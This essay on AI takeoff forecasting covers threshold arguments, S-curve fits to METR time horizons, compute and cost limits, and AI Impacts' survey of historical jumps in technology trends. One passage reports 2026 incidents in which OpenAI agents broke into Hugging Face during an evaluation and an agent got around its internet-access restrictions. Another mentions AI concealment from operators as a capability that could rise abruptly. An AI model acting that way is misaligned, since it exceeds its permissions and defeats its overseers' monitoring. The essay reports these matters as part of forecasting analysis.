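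### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees use twigs to fish for termites, while humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon. This difference in ability seems far out of proportion to the difference between their brains.

Natural selection works by adding genes, and it could not have added very many since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a mind that copes with a vastly wider range of problems. Nuclear engineering did nothing for our ancestors' survival, but the brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to learn it. AI developers might come across a similar change, and there need not be a version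 that is 95% as general and has a tenth of the effect.

Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for science is a good one. Richard Ngo named it the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at science, technology and building up culture, but there was little selection for those changes until these abilities began to improve reproductive success. More generally, Christiano says, progress is continuous on whatever a process selects for, while other traits can change very fast. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they will probably make the simple changes as they go instead of leaving many of them unused.

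Yudkowsky says Christiano is arguing from ignorance. In Yudkowsky's view, Christiano has found a difference between evolution and AI development, but he hasn't worked out what curve AI should follow as a result and just goes back to assuming that smooth progress is the default.

Christiano seems right that the chimpanzee case, a sudden gain in an ability that evolution had not been selecting for, is weak evidence of how that ability grows when thousands of people are trying to improve it. But his rule covers only the abilities that developers aim to improve, such as predicting text or solving tasks that someone can score. An ability that nobody is trying to improve or measure could still change quickly. The ability to hide things from operators might be one, since few developers would set out to produce it.

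The timing also complicates the analogy. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and have had factories for about 250. Most of humanity's power therefore came long after the brains did. One explanation is that the important threshold was in passing on knowledge. Knowledge builds up only if each generation loses less than it discovers, so when the two are about equal, a slight drop in losses can start growth that lasts thousands of years. That would be a threshold of the same kind as k = 1. But language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start, so it isn't clear that this threshold is still ahead of them.

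### Steinhardt's two worldviews

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that people on both sides of such debates rely too heavily on one of two ways of thinking, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. Engineering means measuring trends and extending them, while Philosophy means using first principles and thought experiments to reason about what very capable systems would do. Most machine learning researchers prefer Engineering. Steinhardt leans that way too, but he thinks the history of AI shows that trends alone aren't enough.

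One of his examples is machine translation. Warren Weaver proposed in 1949 that computers could translate by using statistics, but researchers at IBM did not publish their first statistical translation model until 1988. In between, computers were too slow and researchers had too little machine-readable text. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. As storage got cheaper, researchers could switch from programs that followed rules written by people to programs that learned from data.

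Steinhardt dates that shift to around 1995 and lists three more. Around 2015, faster computers did the same for large neural networks. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 was good at picking up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. In 2021, researchers reported "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. The gaps between these dates get shorter, so he remarks that extrapolating from past trends would itself predict more and more frequent breaks in trends.

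Four dates that one person picked from memory are too little evidence for that conclusion. Steinhardt says his list probably suffers from selection bias and favours recent events, though he would still bet on more sudden changes. The storage example also supports extrapolation more than it first appears to. The price of storage was falling all along, so someone who followed it and knew how much text a statistical translator needed could have made a decent guess at when the method would become practical.

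Philosophy can also mislead, because a thought experiment can leave out a decisive detail and nothing in the reasoning will reveal the mistake. Steinhardt says experimental findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the conditions in which researchers first made them. None of his four cases shows a philosopher's argument predicting the change better than data did. He thinks machine learning researchers typically give philosophy about 5% of the weight when they make predictions and that closer to half would be more sensible, though he doesn't claim it is the better method.

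Nuclear fission is a better example of his point than the ones he gives. Physicists knew from Szilard's reasoning that there might be a threshold and what they would need to measure, but the same reasoning also led Szilard to beryllium and indium. Physicists needed experiments to identify uranium and to show that k was 0.87.

### What a forecaster would need to show about AI

Fission proves that a trend can conceal a threshold, and some lakes probably show this too. But people cite uranium and Lake Veluwe because they changed suddenly, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. People rarely discuss cases without a threshold, such as a heap of lead, which never goes critical however much it grows.

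*Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes by increasing internal nutrient recycling* lists five criteria for accepting that a lake has crossed a threshold of this kind: an abrupt shift, a feedback that drives it, only a gradual change in outside conditions, measurements that fall into two distinct groups, and hysteresis. An AI forecaster could drop some of these criteria. A nuclear pile breaks trends even though it has no hysteresis, since the reaction dies away as soon as k falls below 1, and nobody can observe an abrupt shift until it has happened. But the forecaster does need to identify a feedback and a slowly changing quantity that controls it.

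The forecaster also needs to know the critical value of that quantity. Fermi's group knew that k had to reach 1, but nobody has a comparable number for AI. AI research is the most promising candidate for the feedback, since better AI systems could speed up the work of making better ones. Whether that would set off runaway growth depends on how quickly the research gets harder as it advances and how much a shortage of computing power would slow it. There is no agreed scale for rating today's systems on concealment, and the threshold for concealment would also move whenever operators got better at monitoring.

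How much a long, smooth record should reassure us depends on the kind of threshold. If the approach to it would have bent the curve, the way neutron counts climb as k nears 1, then a curve that hasn't bent is some evidence that the threshold is absent or still far off. But if the curve would look the same until the last moment, as Yudkowsky expects of world output, then someone who started out thinking there was a 20% chance of such a threshold should still think it is about 20%, and can't use the record to estimate the date. Szilard was in much the same position in 1933, when he had good reason to take a chain reaction seriously but no way of knowing whether or when it would come.

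## The case that growth will level off

People who expect AI progress to level off need only point to an input that developers can't keep multiplying, and money is an obvious candidate. Their case doesn't depend on a hidden threshold like the one in a nuclear pile. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training leading models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2035, more than any company now earns in revenue in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow eventually, but past data give very little help in predicting when.

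### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve grows at a percentage rate of g(1 − x/K), which barely depends on the ceiling K while the size x is small. If two technologies are at size 1, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000, they grow at 0.99g and 0.999g. If g corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, their doubling times differ by about two days. At size 10, the rates are 0.90g and 0.99g, and the doubling times differ by about three weeks. The gap becomes obvious only around size 50, when the doubling times are 14 months and 7.4 months, but by then the first technology is halfway to its ceiling.

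The problem is worse if the growth isn't logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write S-shaped growth more generally as

x′ = g·H(x)·x

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data come from the stretch where H is close to 1, so they say a lot about g and almost nothing about H. In one of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until x reaches half the ceiling. Up to that point, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000.

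Early adopters can also differ from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population had different immunity and incubation times from the rest. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely, because the early cases carried little information about the rest of the population.

Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to place its turning point too close to the date of the forecast and its ceiling too low, often at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. They cite a July 2020 paper that predicted COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Forecasters have likewise been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production for decades.

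### Two trends that slowed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles per second (5 MHz) in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in 2004, a doubling about every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips had reached just over 6 GHz, whereas continued doubling at that rate would have taken them past 600 GHz.

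Engineers understand the cause well. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a chipmaker shrinks every part of a transistor by a factor of k and lowers its voltage by the same factor. The transistor's power use is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is voltage and f is clock speed. These changes divide C and V by k and allow f to rise k-fold, so power falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

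This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, failed in the mid-2000s because the voltage couldn't keep falling. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off, and the leakage rises exponentially as the design voltage falls. If V stays the same while everything else shrinks and speeds up, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k², so it roughly doubles when k is 1.4. Chipmakers mostly stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

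Clock speeds showed no sign of the coming slowdown. They had doubled about every two years between 1993 and 2004, faster than the long-run average. Voltage would have been a better guide, because it had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1 and engineers knew about the leakage.

Growth in aircraft speeds slowed for a different mix of reasons. The official record rose from 975 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling about every 11 years. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane raised it by 6%, to 3,530 km/h, and no jet has beaten that since. If the earlier pace had continued, the record would now be about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity.

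Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. After the last generation, nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to build the next. At three times the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft so much that aluminium becomes too weak, so the SR-71 was mostly titanium and very expensive. Higher speeds were physically possible, and the rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. But satellites and missiles could do many of the jobs meant for very fast military aircraft, and airlines had even less reason to go faster. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic passenger flights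 over land because of the noise.

We can't use famous cases to estimate how often trends stop, but these two show that physics or a lack of customers can limit growth, and that the limit may not be visible in the trend beforehand.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania tried to find the turning point in AI progress, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, uses METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had found that a logistic curve would reach its turning point only far in the future, but the Pennsylvania team fitted a logistic curve that had already reached it on 6 June 2025.

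METR measures errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two matters equally at two minutes and at two hours. The Pennsylvania team instead fits its S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which makes the two-hour miss count 3,600 times as much. A few models from 2024 and 2025 therefore determine most of the curve, and their horizons had risen in roughly a straight line.

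The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The team concedes that this comparison isn't fair, because METR was minimising a different error. They also judged every fit on the same 15 models they had used to draw the curves, because there were too few to set some aside for testing.

Their more ambitious model splits the horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

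"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model. "Reasoning" is the ability added by training the model to work through problems, and is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The team estimated that base ability reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. They expected reasoning to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

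At most seven of the 15 models are reasoning models, so the team estimated the June 2026 turning point from seven data points or fewer, all from before that date. All three turning points also fall within 15 months of the paper's publication, which is where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put them even if growth weren't slowing.

Later models have gone well past the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection point, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the date on the paper, and METR (2026) puts that model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

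The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives about 7 hours by July 2026. METR had since enlarged its set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by as much as half. Even after cutting the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a third to allow for that change, its horizon was already about 8 hours in February.

Astral Codex Ten lists the paper first among misidentified S-curves, ahead of years of forecasts that solar installations would stop growing. That is a little harsh, since the paper's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it says later data should decide between the curves. But the version accepted by the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and still puts the turning point in the past.

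The paper's argument doesn't depend on its dates. The paper proves that when several S-curves multiply together, growth slows each time one levels off. With two equal curves, the growth rate halves when the first levels off and drops to about zero when the second does. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a steady supply of new techniques, and nobody can tell from a chart of past horizons whether that supply will continue.

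### Has technological change as a whole peaked?

The forecaster Theodore Modis makes the much broader claim in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) that the pace of change in human society may be at its peak.

Modis lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which he dates to 2023. He assumes that all are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to that time. The internet scores highly because AI followed only 28 years later. Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, which he groups as one milestone, score lower because the internet came 46 years after them.

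He then fits a bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate of an S-curve, to the first 13 scores. The curve peaks between the internet and AI. Extending it, he expects the next cluster of milestones, probably including bioengineering and quantum computing, to arrive in about 2050 and to add less complexity than AI.

The fit is close, but the scores depend heavily on which milestones are listed. If Modis had counted the smartphone as a separate milestone in 2007, the gap after the internet would have been 12 years instead of 28, and the internet's score would have more than doubled. His fitted peak also falls at the present, where fitted turning points tend to fall. Modis calls the approach heuristic, and it is weak evidence about AI.

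### What AI developers could run short of

Forecasters can learn more by looking at the resources AI progress uses up, such as electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Developers can often build a data centre faster than they can get a grid connection or a gas turbine to power it.

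Memory chips are another bottleneck. AI processors need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026, and new factories take years to build. Shortages like these would not stop the growth of computing power, but they would slow it well before it reached any final limit.

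The cost of running models may matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the gain from reasoning training comes from letting models think for longer, which developers have to pay for on every task, not just once as with training. Ord also points out that reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training computation, so developers could multiply it many times over at little cost. They can't repeat that once it makes up a large share. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

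OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If usage kept growing at that rate for another year, it would reach about $780,000 a day per researcher. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, but running costs can't rise this fast for long.

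Epoch AI argues that the inputs to AI training can still grow a lot. It estimated in 2024 that power, chips and data would allow training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, roughly in line with past growth. This is an estimate of what companies could build, and they may not find it worth paying for. It also leaves out the cost of running the models afterwards, so it only partly answers Ord.

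METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, since its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

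Developers could also run short of tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Coding may be like the first tenth of the population in the simulated epidemics, and progress on it may be a poor guide to progress on work that depends on judgement.

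So far, the evidence from real work suggests uneven progress more than a plateau. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Naam argues that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's curve predict. He may be right, but that would still be growth, and four months is too short a period to show a ceiling.

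### Deliberate slowdowns

AI companies can also decide to slow down. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

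Curves fitted to earlier data could not include these pauses, because nobody had decided on them yet. But their direct effect is small. A two-week pause in all progress delays the curve by two weeks, and even a year-long pause by every leading developer would delay it by only a year if they later resumed at the old pace. The restrictions would make progress level off only if they lasted and rivals accepted them too. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster in October 2026 than it had been a year earlier, despite its pause.

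Pauses can also change what researchers work on. OpenAI says the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because it hired more people. It also says the growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. If that effort would otherwise have gone into making models more capable, progress could slow even without an announced pause.

A forecast of rapid growth can slow that growth if people act on it. Sandberg and colleagues note that an alarming epidemic forecast may lead people to keep their distance, so that fewer fall ill than predicted. Similarly, if governments conclude from an extrapolated trend that AI will soon be dangerous, they may restrict it, which would help make the extrapolation wrong.

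### When a new S-curve takes over

People who extrapolate from past trends usually reply that a new technique starts to produce rapid gains as the old one levels off. Their best example is reasoning models. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of these models.

Past cases give this reply mixed support. Clock speeds never returned to their old trend, but chipmakers kept increasing total computation by running many processors in parallel, which modern AI relies on. Jets replaced propellers, but no faster aircraft replaced the SR-71. Oil production in the United States peaked in 1970, as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956, then fell for decades. Fracking eventually produced a second S-curve, but production did not pass the old peak until 2018, 48 years later.

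A series of S-curves can itself level off. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire describes this pattern in fundamental physics. Discoveries in each topic followed a logistic curve, and so did the series of topics as a whole, which developed fastest in the early to mid-20th century.

For people who don't know what drives a trend, an Astral Codex Ten essay recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In its version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. If the trend of rapid AI progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. But the essay also recommends counting from the last change in the trend. If reasoning models changed the pace in 2024, the trend is only about two years old, and the chance rises to 50%. The rule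 is a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but its result depends too much on the starting date to settle whether growth will soon level off.

The reply about new S-curves cannot be proved wrong if its supporters treat every slow period as a gap between two curves, because even ten years without progress would not count against it. They can avoid this by saying in advance how long a gap they would accept, for example by predicting that time horizons will double at least once every 18 months.

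People who predict a ceiling can make the same mistake by raising it each time a new model exceeds it. Growth must stop eventually, but that claim can't be tested until someone gives a date or a level. The Pennsylvania team gave dates, so later models could count as evidence against their curve.

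## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Famous cases such as uranium can't show how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out by measuring jumps in technologies as different as ships, explosives and chess programs. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) presents the results, which Katja Grace and her colleagues kept adding to for several years.

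### Measuring a jump in years

The team expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its own example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800 units. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. If a trend grows by a constant percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

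jump = ln(new record / old record) / g − years since the old record

where g is the earlier growth rate. Because the formula subtracts the waiting time, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once doesn't count as a jump.

AI Impacts (2019) explains that researchers used their own judgement to divide each history into periods and to decide whether progress in each period was linear or exponential. They then calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last records in the period. A jump equal to at least ten years of progress at that rate counted as "substantial", and one equal to at least a hundred years counted as "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

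Christopher Columbus's voyages show why the team needed the label "robust". He crossed the Atlantic at about 3.3 knots on his first voyage and 5.8 knots on his second, in 1493. Estimated speeds had barely risen in the previous five centuries, so the increase counts as a jump of 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate. Columbus was faster because he knew where he was going, not because he had new technology. The team did not count this jump as robust.

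### What AI Impacts found

The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of ten years or more. It judged only 20 of them robust, and 14 of those were large. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several records at once.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump every thousand years, and these jumps contributed about 14% of its total progress. In the trends that had at least one, they contributed 38%. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

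### How four of the jumps happened

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and the record speed had risen from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Aircraft had been getting faster for years before they affected the transatlantic speed record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the liner that held the record in 1909, and its successors improved quickly. But an aircraft could not compete for the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace thinks that when aircraft reached this range, many years of steady gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

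The jump in explosives was much bigger. Over more than a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

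Nuclear weapons seem to have jumped so far ahead in explosive power because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Even if a bomb's power had risen smoothly with the amount of fuel, the first useful nuclear bomb would probably have been far ahead of TNT. So although nuclear weapons depend on a chain reaction, this jump doesn't seem to support Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and the Chicago pile. As Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Yudkowsky's analogy is about a single pile going quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive.

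Heavy spending also contributed to the jump to nuclear weapons. Physicists mostly came to believe such weapons were possible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the physics may explain the spending, since a small yearly budget makes little sense once a huge jump looks achievable.

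The superconductor jump came from a new class of materials. The highest temperature at which any known material carried electricity without resistance had risen from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, and the leading theory appeared to rule out anything much above 30 K. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller searched among oxides instead of the usual metal alloys, and in 1986 found one that worked at 35 K. This was only modestly ahead of the trend, but it showed other physicists where to search, and in 1987 they found that YBa2Cu3O7, a related copper oxide, worked at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts that second discovery as a jump of 140 years.

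The fourth case is the *Great Eastern*, designed by the unusually ambitious engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. When it was launched in 1858, it was the largest ship ever, with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Its builders used iron in innovative ways, but it never filled its holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) estimates that it was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. The team had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had been nearly as large as any civilian ship three years before the launch.

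### How the choice of curve changes the size of a jump

The 416-year figure assumes that ships had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's records fit a hyperbola well:

tonnage = (1/(c·year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 3. Measured against it, all eleven jumps the team had found in the Navy's tonnage disappear, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in weight.

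The *Great Eastern* was still remarkable. The hyperbola predicts ships of any size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years ahead of it. The hyperbola also failed almost immediately. A forecaster who had noticed how well it fitted would have been less surprised by the *Great Eastern* but badly wrong about the next 40 years, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

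The estimated size of a jump also depends on the period used to calculate the old rate and on what is measured. AI Impacts measured growth from 1637. Warships grew about three times as fast between 1839 and 1855, and at that rate the *Great Eastern* was about 130 years ahead of the trend. In an earlier study, *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used length instead of tonnage and estimated a jump of about 40 years.

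The table lists all ten events. The last column shows the size of each jump recalculated from the same records, using an exponential trend where AI Impacts used a straight line and a straight line where it used an exponential.

| Event and measure | AI Impacts' figure, in years | With the other curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | 8,500 (exponential) | 36,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 (speed of a short message) | 2,085 (straight line) | 200 |
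| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (tonnage) | 416 (exponential) | 1,800 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 (speed of a short message) | 1,335 (straight line) | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude) | 227 (straight line) | 60 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed) | 351 (straight line) | 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (span) | 132 (straight line) | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (power for a given weight) | 7,000 (exponential) | 3.8 million |
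| Intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed across the Atlantic) | 500 (straight line) | 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 (superconducting temperature) | 140 (straight line) | 33 |

With the other curve, five of the ten jumps drop below a century and the 1919 flight barely reaches one. AI Impacts chose whichever curve seemed to fit better, so the last column isn't a correction. All ten events were more than a decade ahead of trend on either curve, which is good evidence that they were real surprises. The estimates of their size are much less reliable, and so is the claim that 32% of the trends had a jump of over a century.

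### Where the team found no jump

Some of the most celebrated inventions made little visible difference to trends, and penicillin is the clearest example. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time it came into use, but the fastest fall began slightly earlier, and no year's figure was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Grace writes that doctors already had a fairly effective drug, the "magic bullet", which was terrible to take. Penicillin may have been little better at curing patients who completed their treatment, but it was much easier to tolerate.

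Telecommunications also progressed smoothly on two measures. The team combined how much data a link can carry with how far it can carry it, and found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both the telegraph and optical fibre. It also found none in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic was a huge jump in speed for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

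Two of the trends were in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of trend.

The AlexNet result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, and the winning error rate had fallen from about 28% to 26%. AlexNet cut it to about 16%. At the earlier rate of progress, even a program that made no mistakes would have been just under ten years ahead of the trend. The team also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which don't limit how far ahead a result can be, but it still had only two years of earlier data.

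Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting both robust and non-robust jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

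This fits Christiano's argument that jumps happen mostly where few people are trying. Brunel could build a ship several times too big because hardly anyone else wanted one. Nuclear weapons also support the argument, because they were a very large jump in power for their weight but apparently not in power for their cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, explosive energy equal to a ton of TNT cost about $17,000 from an additional early atomic bomb and about $10,500 from TNT itself. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

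AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress in cost is smooth because people care a lot about cost, so they look hard for savings and find plenty of small ones. If that is right, scores on AI benchmarks that many companies compete on should jump less often than the height of towers does. But there is little evidence for this. The team tried to measure overall value for money in only three of the 38 trends, and it was so hard to measure that they could easily have missed a jump.

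### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump affects a forecast much more if progress then continues at a faster rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that fast progress may continue.

AI Impacts calculates that a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, was 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed records in 1956, and that the record's average growth rose from 16 miles per hour a year to 129 with that jet. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the material YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

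Grace is very tentative about this. She made the count "at a glance", warns that the numbers may be a bit off, and says someone should check the pattern before relying on it. The method may also produce some of the overlap, because researchers started a new period when recent records had moved far enough from the old trend, and a large jump is the kind of record that would make them do so.

A new pace may not last, either. The figure of 5.7 kelvin a year for superconductors matches a line from the record temperature of 35 K in 1986 to that of 203 K in 2015. The 2015 record is for hydrogen sulphide, which had to be squeezed to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, according to Physics World's *temperatures rising*. At ordinary pressure, the record reached about 133 K in 1993 and stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting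 temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Physicists at the University of Houston raised it to 151 K in 2026, according to Power Systems Design's *University of Houston Physicists Break Superconductivity Temperature Record* (2026).

The gain since 1993 has averaged about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before the jump. So for materials usable outside a high-pressure laboratory, the fast period lasted about seven years. The *Great Eastern* had even less effect on the pace, since other shipbuilders took four decades to catch up.

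### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts selected trends by looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Because this method favors trends with jumps, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. There is also some bias toward undercounting, because the team studied many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

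The 12 trends with large robust jumps also provide fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because it set records on three measures of height, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two. The pyramid is a doubtful case because the trend before it consists of structures about 5 and 13 metres tall, built thousands of years apart. Archaeologists may not know about other structures, and those gaps in the record could make gradual progress look sudden.

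The judgement about which jumps were robust also has a large effect, since it removed 68 of the 88. The team left out a jump of about 1,000 years in the brightness of artificial light in 1943, and a 180-year jump in book production around the invention of the printing press, because the earlier trends were too unclear, but someone else might have kept them. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but she would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events. Her confidence seems reasonable for the list of events, but not for the sizes of the jumps.

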